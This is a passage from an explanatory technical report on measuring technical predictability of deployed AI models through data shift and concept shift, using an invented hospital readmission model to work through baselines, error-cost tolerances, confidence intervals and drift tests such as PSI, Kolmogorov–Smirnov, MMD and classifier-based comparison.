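# Data shift and concept shift as measures of technical predictability in deployed AI systems

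## What technical predictability means and how shift affects it

Technical predictability is the degree to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs a task as well as it did in testing or in earlier use. A developer tests a system on a collection of cases, records how often its answers are right, and releases it to handle new cases. If its performance then falls or varies from month to month, its technical predictability is low, even if it did well in the test.

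Changes in the world can make the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was tested, even when the system itself stays the same. Data shift is a change in the cases a system receives, either in their features or in how common each outcome is. Concept shift is a change in which answer is right for the same input, or in how likely an answer is to be right. Either is called drift when it happens over time. Operators monitor deployed AI systems for both kinds of shift, and they also try to measure directly how often the outputs are correct and how long they stay correct.

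In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to predict, yes or no, whether a patient going home that day will be back as an emergency within thirty days. The model's input is the patient's record. Its developers froze it after training, so it no longer learns. Group A, 80% of the cases, consists of patients with a long history at the hospital, and the model is correct for 95% of them. Group B, the other 20%, consists of patients new to the hospital, whose records are thin, and the model is correct for 80% of them. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. The true answer for each patient, called the label, takes up to thirty days to arrive. Before release, the hospital set a tolerance of 90%, the lowest performance at which it may still rely on the model.

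### Where the term comes from

Worry about unpredictable machines is about as old as machine learning. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen, and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel disputed this the same year. But much of the present vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where whoever launches a system needs some idea beforehand of what it will do.

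Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ on whether these systems are predictable. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects twelve definitions from states and international organisations. NATO contrasts an automated system, which follows fixed rules to a predictable outcome, with an autonomous one, whose course of action may be the best available but still unpredictable. France held in 2016 that a lethal autonomous weapon would most likely have to learn for itself and would therefore be unpredictable. The British Ministry of Defence wrote in 2018 that the overall activity of an autonomous unmanned aircraft will be predictable, although individual actions may not be.

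The British sentence only makes sense if "predictable" has more than one meaning. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability, operational predictability and the predictability of effects. Technical predictability concerns a system's performance. Writers on military AI judge it by how often and for how long the system's outputs are correct, and by how well the system handles data unlike the data it was trained and tested on. Operational predictability is the degree to which people can foresee what a system will do in a particular setting. The predictability of effects concerns the consequences of the system's actions.

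Holland Michel's example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be exceptionally reliable and perform as well as it did in every test, but its operators still cannot list the turns it will take because they do not know what is in the tunnels. Similarly, even if the hospital model holds steady at 92%, the ward manager cannot say which of tomorrow's patients it will flag. Once she has the list, she still cannot be sure whether the flags will lead to extra phone calls, longer stays, or nothing at all.

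Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" Their question covers correct and incorrect outcomes alike, since what matters to them is whether people could have foreseen the outcome at the time of deployment. A right answer that nobody expected counts as unpredictable on this view, which puts it closer to Holland Michel's operational sense than to his technical one. They are also pessimistic about the technical side. So many steps go into designing, building and deploying a system that nobody can account for every source of error, they argue, and a system free of such errors may still produce outcomes that are formally correct and unwanted. (Their eight policy recommendations include certification schemes that assess predictability.)

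Measuring technical predictability therefore addresses only part of the question Taddeo and colleagues pose. Monitoring usually starts with that part because it can be quantified.

### Predictability, accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct over a set of cases. In engineering, reliability usually means the ability to work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Technical predictability compares a system's current performance with its past performance, so it can be high even when both are poor. A model that was right 60% of the time in testing and has been right 60% of the time every month since is very predictable, but too inaccurate for most hospitals to want.

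The reverse case is more troublesome. A self-driving car might complete 99.9% of its journeys safely, with rare failures that follow no pattern anyone has found. The car is accurate, and its yearly failure rate may be stable, but a passenger about to set off cannot tell whether this journey will be one of the failures.

*Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a research programme on that second kind of unpredictability. Computer scientists have traditionally hoped for systems that are provably correct on every input. Machine learning researchers settled for systems that are probably correct, meaning right on average. Zhou and colleagues want *predictably valid* systems, which are imperfect, but for which people can predict precisely and reliably which cases will succeed. "Validity" here means whatever outcome matters in the application,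 such as correctness or safety.

Their main illustration has six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same expected validity of 62.5%. They differ in where the failures lie, which the average does not show. One system fails on winding roads and another in fog, so a passenger can use a simple function of a single feature to decide when to stay at home. In two more, failures depend on both features together, which is still manageable. For the remaining two, no simple function of winding and fog separates good journeys from bad ones, if a pattern exists at all.

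Zhou and colleagues turn the idea into a formula for unpredictability:

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here $i$ is the case, $s$ the system, $u$ the user, $V$ validity and $v$ its actual value. The function $\hat p$ is a forecaster, or "assessor", that estimates the chance of success before the system runs. $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts, and $F_b$ is the family of forecasters that a given budget allows. So $Q$ is the average penalty of the best forecaster within that budget. Suppose the penalty is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, even a perfect forecaster has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. $Q$ is zero both for a system that always succeeds and for one that always fails.

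A second example in the same work illustrates this last point with a classifier that sends consumer complaints to one of five departments. A router that is always right and one that is always wrong both score 1.00 on predictability, with validity of 1.00 and 0.00 respectively. The figures for the cases in between are harder to accept, because they don't fit the paper's definition of predictability as the chance that the best assessor correctly anticipates success or failure. Zhou and colleagues give a predictability of 0.20 to a router that picks departments at random, and 0.70 to one that always picks the same department and is correct for 15% of complaints. But an assessor that always forecasts "wrong" would be right about 80% of the random router's outputs and 85% of the constant router's. The constant router is still more predictable on these figures, so randomness does make a system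 harder to predict, but the gap is much smaller than the published one.

An early test of this kind of forecasting, from 2022, used four versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to reformat data. A small assessor estimated the chance of success for each item, and the researchers rejected every item below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures but also lost 1.5% of the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues also report on ADeLe, a newer framework that rates each task on 18 scales of the abilities it demands. An assessor trained on those ratings forecast the success of 15 language models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Its forecasts were nearly perfectly calibrated (the predicted chances of success closely matched how often the models succeeded), even on kinds of task absent from its training.

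People are much worse at this kind of prediction. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux, which Zhou and colleagues summarise, participants lost trust in an AI system after one mistake on a question they found easy and trusted it too much after one success on a hard one. Their forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, roughly what they would have scored by answering "50%" to every question, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

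The hospital already has a crude assessor, which is to expect 95% for a patient in group A and 80% for a patient in group B. But any assessor that learns from past cases depends, like the system it assesses, on future cases resembling past ones in the ways that matter.

### The kinds of shift

Statisticians describe "resembling past cases" with a joint distribution. Let $X$ be the input (the patient's record) and $Y$ the label (whether the patient came back). The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of record and outcome. One can split it in two ways:

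$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The joint probability of a patient's record and outcome, $P(X, Y)$, can be factored in two ways. One multiplies the probability of the record, $P(X)$, by the probability of the outcome given that record, $P(Y \mid X)$. The other multiplies the probability of the outcome, $P(Y)$, by the probability of the record among patients with that outcome, $P(X \mid Y)$. In each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

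- **Covariate shift**: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input feature.) Older patients begin to arrive, but a patient with a given record is as likely to come back as before.
- **Label shift**: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. In a bad influenza winter there are more sick people, and the sick look the way the sick always looked.
- **Concept shift**: $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. Patients with the same record now fare differently, or the hospital has changed what it counts as an emergency return.

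Data shift, as defined at the start, includes both covariate shift and label shift. Real changes often involve more than one kind of shift at once.

Terminology varies between fields. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift". Researchers who work on data streams often call any change in the joint distribution "concept drift". They call it "real" when $P(Y \mid X)$ changes and "virtual" when only $P(X)$ does, so virtual concept drift is not concept shift as this report uses the term. Vendors of monitoring software tend to use "data drift" for changes in the inputs alone. Military work usually uses the broader term "distributional shift", as in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force on detecting network intrusions and malware.

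### Why the categories overlap

The definitions are less clear-cut than they look. Suppose a diagnostic classifier, separate from the hospital model, has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of people who don't. If 10% of patients have the disease, then out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who are well. A positive result is therefore right 90 times in 180, or 50% of the time.

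If the disease becomes twice as common, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill and 800 are well. The classifier correctly flags 180 of the ill and wrongly flags 80 of the well, so a positive result is now right 180 times in 260, or 69% of the time. The classifier is the same, and ill and well patients each show the same signs as before, so this is pure label shift as defined above.

It is also concept shift, because disease has become more likely for the same input. This follows from Bayes' rule, which links the two ways of splitting the joint distribution. When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of disease in the population rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the odds for each input rise by the same factor. An input that used to mean a 50% chance of disease now means odds of 2.25:1, the same 69% as above. The probability stays the same only for inputs where it was already exactly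 zero or one.

Overall accuracy stays at 900 correct results per 1,000 patients after the change, because the classifier is equally accurate for ill and well patients. Someone who monitored only accuracy would miss the large change in what a positive result means and the rise from 1.2% to 2.7% in the share of ill people among those the classifier cleared. Whether a system still performs "as well as it did in testing" depends on which measure of performance is used.

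Conversely, covariate shift, a change in $P(X)$, can also change $P(Y)$. If patients in the hospital's group B return more often than patients in group A, an influx of group B patients raises the overall return rate, even though the probability of return for a patient with any given record stays the same.

Whether a change counts as data shift or concept shift also depends on what the system records. If the hospital model's input did not show whether a patient was new to the hospital, either in its own field or through the length of the history, the same influx of group B would leave the inputs looking the same as before. The outcomes for a given input would still change, so the shift in patients would appear in the data as concept shift.

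So is the distinction worth keeping? I would not be the only reader tempted to drop it, but the repair depends on it.

If only the prevalence of the outcome has changed, an analyst can recompute every probability from the new prevalence without retraining the model. No such correction exists when the relationship between a record and its outcome has changed, so someone has to collect new labels and probably retrain the model.

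### How a frozen model becomes less correct

A frozen model of the simplest kind gives the same output to the same input every time. It can look strange that such a model should get worse. The explanation is that correctness is a relation between an output and a label, and freezing the model fixes only the output. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on input $x$. Its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x P(X = x)\; P(Y = f(x) \mid X = x)$$

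that is, the chance that each input turns up, times the chance that the model's fixed answer to it is right, summed over all inputs. The function $f$ stays the same, but both probabilities belong to the world and can change.

According to a UNIDIR report quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, a system that keeps learning in use is no longer the system its examiners verified. Freezing the model removes this problem, though not entirely for systems whose output varies for the same input. Once the model is frozen, a lasting fall in accuracy, beyond what chance would produce in a limited sample, must come from a change in $P(X)$, $P(Y \mid X)$, or both.

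Two hospital examples show the difference. In one, a neighbouring hospital closes and its patients arrive, so that groups A and B each make up half of the cases. The model's accuracy within each group is unchanged, but more of the cases now come from the group it handles badly. In the other, the mix of patients stays the same, but the hospital starts sending nurses to visit group A patients at home. Some patients with records that used to predict an emergency return now stay well. The model still outputs yes for them, so its accuracy in group A drops from 95% to 90%.

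| Situation | Share of group A | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B | Overall accuracy | Visible in the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 80% | 95% | 80% | 92% | – |
| Neighbouring hospital closes | 50% | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | Yes |
| Home visits begin | 80% | 90% | 80% | 88% | No |

Both changes push the model's accuracy below its 90% tolerance by nearly the same amount, so the fall in accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause. A fairly small change of either kind would breach the tolerance. If accuracy within each group stays as it was at release, overall accuracy drops below 90% once group B makes up more than a third of the cases. It also drops below 90% if the mix stays as it was at release but accuracy in group A falls below 92.5%.

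Data shift can also raise accuracy. If group A grew to 90% of the cases, overall accuracy would rise to 93.5%, but an alarm that reacted to any change in the mix would still go off.

After the neighbouring hospital closes, the crude assessor's estimate of "95% for group A, 80% for group B" is still correct, and anyone who counts the new arrivals can calculate the new average of 87.5% before any labels arrive. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, the model has become less valid on average, but its validity on a given case is as predictable as before. After the home visits begin, the assessor is wrong about group A, and counting patients will not correct it. The patient records look the same, so the frozen model flags the same share of patients as before. The change shows only in the labels, which arrive up to thirty days after each patient goes home.

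## Fixing the baseline for comparison

The baseline is an earlier record of the system's inputs, outputs and performance. Staff need it to tell whether group B has grown after the neighbouring hospital closes, and whether accuracy has changed after the home visits begin. The hospital has to make this record before release, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it once the software has changed and staff have edited the old patient files.

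### What to record

The baseline record starts with the exact version of the model and of the software that prepares its inputs, because a frozen model can still behave differently if a technician updates the code that turns a patient's file into numbers. The next entry is the input distribution, which covers the shares of groups A and B, the spread of ages, and how often each field is empty. For a yes/no model, the output distribution is the share of patients it flags, which is worth recording because it is available the same day, up to a month before the labels. The record also includes performance overall and for each subgroup, with the number of cases behind each figure. The last entry is the conditions of use under which the test results hold, such as adults going home from this hospital whose files are retrieved on the day they leave.

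Developers already record part of the baseline in model cards and data sheets. A model card describes a model's design, test results, intended use and known limits, and a data sheet describes how a dataset's makers collected it. Neither covers what happens after release. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a format that records each run of a medical model in nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, intermediate results, outputs, outcomes and feedback. A hospital that logged its pre-release test in the same format could compare the test with later use field by field.

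The age of a laboratory measurement can matter as much as its value. At the University Hospital of Bern, MedLog entries covered 212 patients and BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell as the age of the last laboratory measurement rose from under 2 hours to over 22. Clinicians at the bedside could not see this pattern. A baseline that gave BEACON's average performance without the age of the measurements would be a poor guide for a ward that orders fewer tests.

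### Which data to compare with

The training data are usually the largest collection available and are a reasonable reference for comparing inputs alone. In *AI Hazard Management*, Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023) suggest comparing the training data at fixed intervals with a sample from operation, such as voltage and current readings from a power grid. But a model is usually more accurate on cases it learned from than on new ones, so accuracy on the training data tends to overstate accuracy in use. Developers may also have added extra returning patients to give the model more to learn from, in which case the training data no longer match any real population.

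Held-out test data give a fairer accuracy figure if the developers kept them out of training. Schnitzer and colleagues count the use of test data in training among their 24 hazards. But even a fairer figure doesn't reflect the difference between an archive and a live ward. An archived record may contain a laboratory result that arrived the day after the patient went home, which the live model will not have. And if the developers drew training and test patients at random from the same years, the two sets share the same seasons and record-keeping habits.

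A baseline from the first weeks of use avoids both problems because it comes from the real patients and software, but it hides any fault that was there from the start. If the hospital model enters use at 88%, that baseline treats 88% as normal, and an alarm that detects change will not go off. Staff also react to a new system. In Bern, 16.5% of BEACON's alarms came within an hour of admission, at about the same rate for patients who later deteriorated and those who stayed stable, so the team began to withhold these early alerts from physicians. The number of alerts delivered before that decision is therefore the wrong baseline for the weeks after it.

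The hospital can reasonably take its baseline for performance from the held-out test, and its baseline for input and output distributions from the first weeks of use, after checking those weeks against the test data. If the two differ, the shift happened before monitoring began, and the hospital should find its cause before accepting it as normal. Accuracy during those weeks can't be checked until thirty days after the last patient from that period goes home.

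### Seasons and moving windows

Anyone measuring shift must also choose the period that the reference data covers. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of drift detection without labels, distinguishes three kinds of reference window. A fixed window keeps the same sample until someone resets it, a growing window adds every new case, and a sliding window keeps its length and moves with the data.

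A sliding window can miss slow drift. Suppose 1,000 patients go home each month, and group B's share rises from 20% by one point a month. Chance alone can make two months differ by about 3.5 points, so comparing each month with the one before will rarely detect a one-point rise. With a fixed reference month, the difference exceeds what chance would explain in about the fourth month. The sliding comparison still shows nothing unusual in the fourteenth month, when group B makes up 34% of cases and overall accuracy has dropped to 89.9%, which is below the tolerance.

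Growing windows have a milder form of the same fault. Kuang and Xia (2026) explain in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that cases from after a change enter the reference set and make later cases look less unusual, especially if the change comes early, while the set is small. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this "test-time contamination". A fixed reference reduces it, but the statistical tests that compare windows must then allow for repeated use of one sample. Kuang and Xia prove that the size of that sample limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the shape of the data.

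*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses a moving reference for data from the Harvard Dataverse and a fixed one for a benchmark from the online retailer Trendyol, where the fixed reference also needs much less computing. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), large windows may miss rapid drift and small ones may miss gradual change. A hospital that has the resources for two comparisons could use a short sliding window to detect sudden faults and a fixed reference to detect slow ones.

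If a fixed reference consists of test patients who were all discharged in summer, the first influenza winter will look like drift, even though it may be like every winter before it. A one-month sliding window may raise two alarms, one when the influenza season starts and one when it ends. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising shifts in medical data, recommends balanced sampling across seasons, performance figures for each season, and monitoring thresholds that account for the season. A reference that covers a whole year includes every season but averages them, so an unusually bad January may go undetected. Comparing January with the previous January reduces the effect of season, but it leaves only about a twelfth of the cases for comparison, and a new system has no data from the previous January.

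Sometimes no past period is a suitable baseline. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-alert model in April 2020, after changes in the patient population during the COVID-19 pandemic caused spurious alerts.

### Setting the tolerance from the cost of errors

Schnitzer and colleagues want the limits on error rates to reflect how much harm an error can do, since a missed illness can do more harm than a hiring tool's failure to pick out a suitable applicant. They would have domain experts and business staff set the limits with the data scientists. The hospital could derive its 90% from a comparison with what it would do without the model.

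Say that a missed return costs £1,400, including some allowance for harm to the patient, and a needless flag costs £200 in nurses' time. In the test the model made 80 errors on 1,000 patients, of which 20 were missed returns and 60 were needless flags. The average error therefore cost (20 × £1,400 + 60 × £200) / 80 = £500. Running the model costs £10 per patient. Without it, ward staff would make the predictions themselves and be wrong for 12% of patients, which at the same £500 per error comes to £60 per patient. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, it is worth keeping as long as

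$$(1-a)\times 500 + 10 \le 60, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a \ge 0.90.$$

The answer holds only for that mix of errors. If missed returns rose to half of all errors, the average error would cost £800 and the break-even accuracy would be 93.75%. A model still at 92% would then cost more than it saved without breaching the tolerance. The hospital would benefit from a separate limit on missed returns. People will also disagree about the £1,400 figure, which is a good reason to settle it before the results come in.

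### How certain the baseline is

The 92% is an estimate from 1,000 patients, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{1000}} = 0.92 \pm 0.017,$$

or 90.3% to 93.7%. Halving its width would take four times as many patients. The interval covers only the luck of the draw, and a test on the wrong season or the wrong wards can be off by much more.

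How much this matters depends on the form of the tolerance. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) mainly consider a relative tolerance, which permits a set increase over the baseline error rate. They measure the error rate on a held-out sample, then add a margin for uncertainty in that measurement and the permitted increase. The alarm goes off only when a lower bound on the current error rate exceeds the total. For the hospital, an 8% error rate plus a margin of 1.7 points and a permitted increase of 2 points makes 11.7%. A model whose error rate had risen to 11.5% might therefore never set off the alarm, even though the limit would be 10% without the margin. Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious bound that Podkopaev and Ramdas also discuss, would widen the margin to 4.3 points.

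Their method works equally well with an absolute threshold, such as the hospital's 90%. The alarm rule then doesn't use the baseline estimate. The hospital still needs that estimate to judge whether the model met the tolerance at release, and the lower end of its interval is 90.3%, only 0.3 percentage points above the threshold.

### What a single average conceals

If group B's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, overall accuracy would fall only from 92% to 90%, because group B makes up a fifth of the cases. If group A's accuracy rose one point to 96% in the same period, group B's could fall four points to 76% and overall accuracy would stay at 92%.

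*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a readmission model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point gap may be clinically unimportant overall but still include a harmful drop for some subgroup. The paper's method for finding such subgroups requires a domain expert to choose in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth attention, because staff who receive alarms about negligible shifts learn to ignore alarms.

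*Emerging algorithmic bias* provides evidence that this happens in real populations, using 1,739,666 surgical cases from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained models on 2013 data to predict readmission, death and pneumonia within thirty days of surgery, then checked them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Gaps between groups shifted over time, even in models the researchers kept updating for the whole population. While the gaps were shifting, updates sometimes closed them and sometimes widened them. A hospital that tracks only the average would not know whether an update had closed or widened the gaps.

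Subgroup baselines are less certain than the overall one, however:

| Patients | Test cases | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 92% | 90.3% to 93.7% |
| Group A | 800 | 95% | 93.5% to 96.5% |
| Group B | 200 | 80% | 74.5% to 85.5% |

If the hospital set a separate tolerance of 75% for group B, this test could not quite show whether the model met it at release. Making group B's interval as narrow as the overall one would take about 2,200 group B patients, eleven times as many as the test had. Testing more patients from the small group is often the cheapest way to improve a baseline, as long as the analyst weights the groups by their real shares when computing the overall average.

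### The operating domain and unfamiliar cases

All these figures apply to the test conditions. Safety engineers record such conditions as an "operational design domain". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) define it by describing the environment and the system, with explicit bounds such as maximum rainfall or wind speed. Outside those bounds, the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough to use) no longer holds. For the hospital model, the bounds might be a minimum age, a list of wards and a set of fields that must not be empty. Ordinary software can check each of these before the model runs.

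Such rules cannot catch every unfamiliar case. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images may include too few examples for the model to learn it. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of how its developers tuned the training. Out-of-distribution detection is a family of techniques for recognising such inputs one at a time. A simple version measures how far a new record is from its nearest neighbours in the training data and flags the record if the distance exceeds a set limit. The hospital can then send the case to a doctor instead of relying on the model.

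Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a detector by its false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 patients in a month are unlike the training data, and that the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 58 patients, only 8 of whom are unlike the training data. Cases that differ only slightly from the training data are the hardest to detect. A flag also does not mean that the output is wrong, and Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe". A system may handle an unfamiliar case well, though its test results give no assurance that it will.

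A detector of this kind can also flag no records while the model's accuracy falls. When the neighbouring hospital closes, more group B patients arrive, but each resembles those already in the training data, so no single record looks unusual. The hospital can detect the change only by comparing whole groups of records with the baseline.

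## Detecting changes in the cases the system meets

To compare whole groups of records, the hospital needs a measure of how far current patients differ from the baseline and a threshold for acting on that difference. In a two-sample test, the analyst calculates how large a difference chance would produce between two samples from the same population, and counts anything larger as a shift. Many companies use fixed limits instead. Neither approach needs labels, so the hospital can make the comparison on the day patients go home.

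### Population stability index

Late labels are a worse problem for banks than for the hospital. A credit scorecard is a model that predicts whether a customer will fail to repay, and a bank may have to wait a year to find out if the prediction was right. In the meantime, banks check whether their current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built the scorecard, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) describe in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*.

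Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature into groups, such as age bands, and records each group's share at baseline, $q_i$, and now, $p_i$. Then

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The index is zero when no share has changed, and it has no upper limit. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb: below 0.1 the change is very slight, from 0.1 to 0.2 it is minor, and above 0.2 it is significant. Some banks set the threshold for a significant change at 0.25 instead.

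When the neighbouring hospital closes, the mix of groups A and B goes from 80/20 to 50/50, so

$$\text{PSI} = (0.5-0.8)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + (0.5-0.2)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.141 + 0.275 \approx 0.42.$$

That is far above both limits. If group A grows to 90% instead, the two terms are 0.012 and 0.069, and the index is about 0.08. The closure lowers the model's accuracy to 87.5%, while the growth of group A raises it to 93.5%. The index is positive in both cases because the formula does not include the model's accuracy on each group.

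The hospital also can't judge the size of the effect from the size of the index. When group B makes up a third of the cases, the model's accuracy falls two points to the 90% tolerance, which uses up the hospital's whole margin. The index is then only 0.09, which counts as "very slight", as does the 0.08 that goes with a gain of 1.5 points. To find the effect, the hospital still has to weight each group's accuracy by its new share of the cases.

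The index also depends on how cases are grouped. If the top age band is "65 and over" and the average age within it rises from 70 to 80, the index stays at zero. If a group disappears, the logarithm is infinite, so most software replaces the group's zero share with a small number, which largely determines the result.

When samples are small, a detector can raise alarms even though nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on census income data for thirty simulated days without any change. With ten groups per feature and a limit of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised an alarm on all thirty days when each day had 50 records, on about twelve days with 150 records, and on fewer than one with 250. Chance explains much of this. If the baseline sample is large, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly the number of groups minus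 one, divided by the number of new records. With 50 records a day, that is 9/50 = 0.18 for each of the 14 features, so on almost any day at least one feature will exceed 0.2.

By the same reasoning, chance alone would give the hospital a value of about 0.002 with two groups and 1,000 patients in each sample. The 0.08 from the growth of group A is about forty times that, even though the rule of thumb treats it as negligible. Du Pisanie and colleagues regard such rules as hard to justify statistically, but they also doubt significance tests in large samples, where almost any difference is significant. If the hospital compared two samples of 100,000 patients, a rise in group B from 20.0% to 20.5% would easily be statistically significant, but it would lower the model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. One alternative they propose is to report how much the two distributions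 overlap. The overlap is 70% after the closure and 90% after the growth of group A, which a ward manager can understand without a rule of thumb.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a numerical feature such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does without groups. For every age $z$, the analyst finds the share of patients who are that age or younger, once in the baseline, $F_{\text{ref}}(z)$, and once in the current sample, $F_{\text{new}}(z)$. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

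$$D = \sup_z \left| F_{\text{new}}(z) - F_{\text{ref}}(z) \right|.$$

With 1,000 patients in each sample, chance produces a gap of more than 6.1 percentage points only one time in twenty. If 40% of the baseline patients were under 65 and only 30% are now, the ten-point gap is clear evidence of a shift. With 100 patients in each sample, that threshold rises to about 19 points, so the same gap could be due to chance.

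Because the test uses cumulative shares, it is least sensitive to changes at the extremes. If the share of patients over 95 triples from 1% to 3%, with no larger change at other ages, the largest gap is two percentage points. That is well under the limit, even though the model's training data may contain the fewest examples of these patients.

A record has many fields, and one test in twenty gives a false alarm by design. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. If the hospital tests 50 fields, each must pass at 0.1% instead of 5%, and the gap it needs rises from 6.1 to 8.7 points. (Repeating the tests every day adds false alarms of its own.)

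Testing each field separately also misses changes in how the fields are related. Suppose that half of the patients live alone, half take blood thinners, and a quarter do both. If the patients who live alone later become the same ones who take blood thinners, each field stays at 50% and single-field tests find no change, even though the share of patients with both has doubled. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, gives the link between age and obesity as a real example, since diets and habits can change it.

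### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records, so it can detect changes in combinations of fields. It starts with a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two records are. A common choice is $e^{-d^2/\sigma}$, where $d$ is the distance between the records and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades. If $r$ and $r'$ are baseline records and $c$ and $c'$ are current ones, then

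$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean of } k(r,r') + \text{mean of } k(c,c') - 2 \times \text{mean of } k(r,c).$$

If the two samples come from the same population, a baseline record is on average as similar to a current record as to another baseline record, so the terms cancel except for noise. In a simple hospital example, two patients have similarity 1 if they belong to the same group and 0 if they don't. Two baseline patients match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After the closure, the probability of a match is 0.50, both for two current patients and for one baseline and one current patient. The result is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. The same calculation for the growth of group A gives 0.02.

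There is no simple table of critical values for the discrepancy, so analysts usually run a permutation test. They pool all the records, split them at random into two new groups, and recalculate the discrepancy. After about a thousand repetitions, they can estimate how often chance alone gives a value as large as the one observed.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that, with a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This is true of whole populations, but a limited sample may not contain enough evidence to reveal a difference. In Singh's experiment, a version of MMD with default settings almost never detected a shift of up to twenty years in age, the only one of 14 features that changed. The distance between two records combines all their features, so the thirteen stable ones can hide the change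 in the other, especially if the features are not on a common scale. MMD also requires many comparisons, about two million for two samples of 1,000 records and a hundred times as many for two samples of 10,000.

### A classifier that separates old data from new

Instead of choosing a distance, the analyst can train a classifier to do the comparison. The steps are:

1. Mark every baseline record "old" and every current record "new", in equal numbers.
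2. Train a classifier on half of the records to predict the mark.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Compare that accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would achieve if nothing had changed.

After the neighbouring hospital closes, the best rule that uses only the patient's group labels group B "new" and group A "old". It is right for 50% of the new patients and 80% of the old ones, or 65% overall. With 1,000 records in the second half, guessing would rarely score above 53%, so this is a clear shift. When group A grows to 90%, the best rule is right 55% of the time, which is enough to detect a shift with 1,000 records but not with 200.

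The method has to learn the difference from half the data before it can test anything, so it needs larger samples than a ready-made distance measure. A classifier that is too simple will also miss a complicated change. But the method identifies the records that look most unlike the baseline. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, suggest asking an expert to label just those records, then checking the deployed model on them.

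This would show the hospital whether the model's overall accuracy had risen or fallen. After the closure, the records most confidently marked "new" belong to group B, where the model is correct for 80%, compared with 92% overall before the change. After group A grows, they belong to group A, where the model is correct for 95%. The 80% estimate overstates the drop after the closure, since overall accuracy has fallen only to 87.5%.

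Without such labels, all of these measures treat good and bad changes alike:

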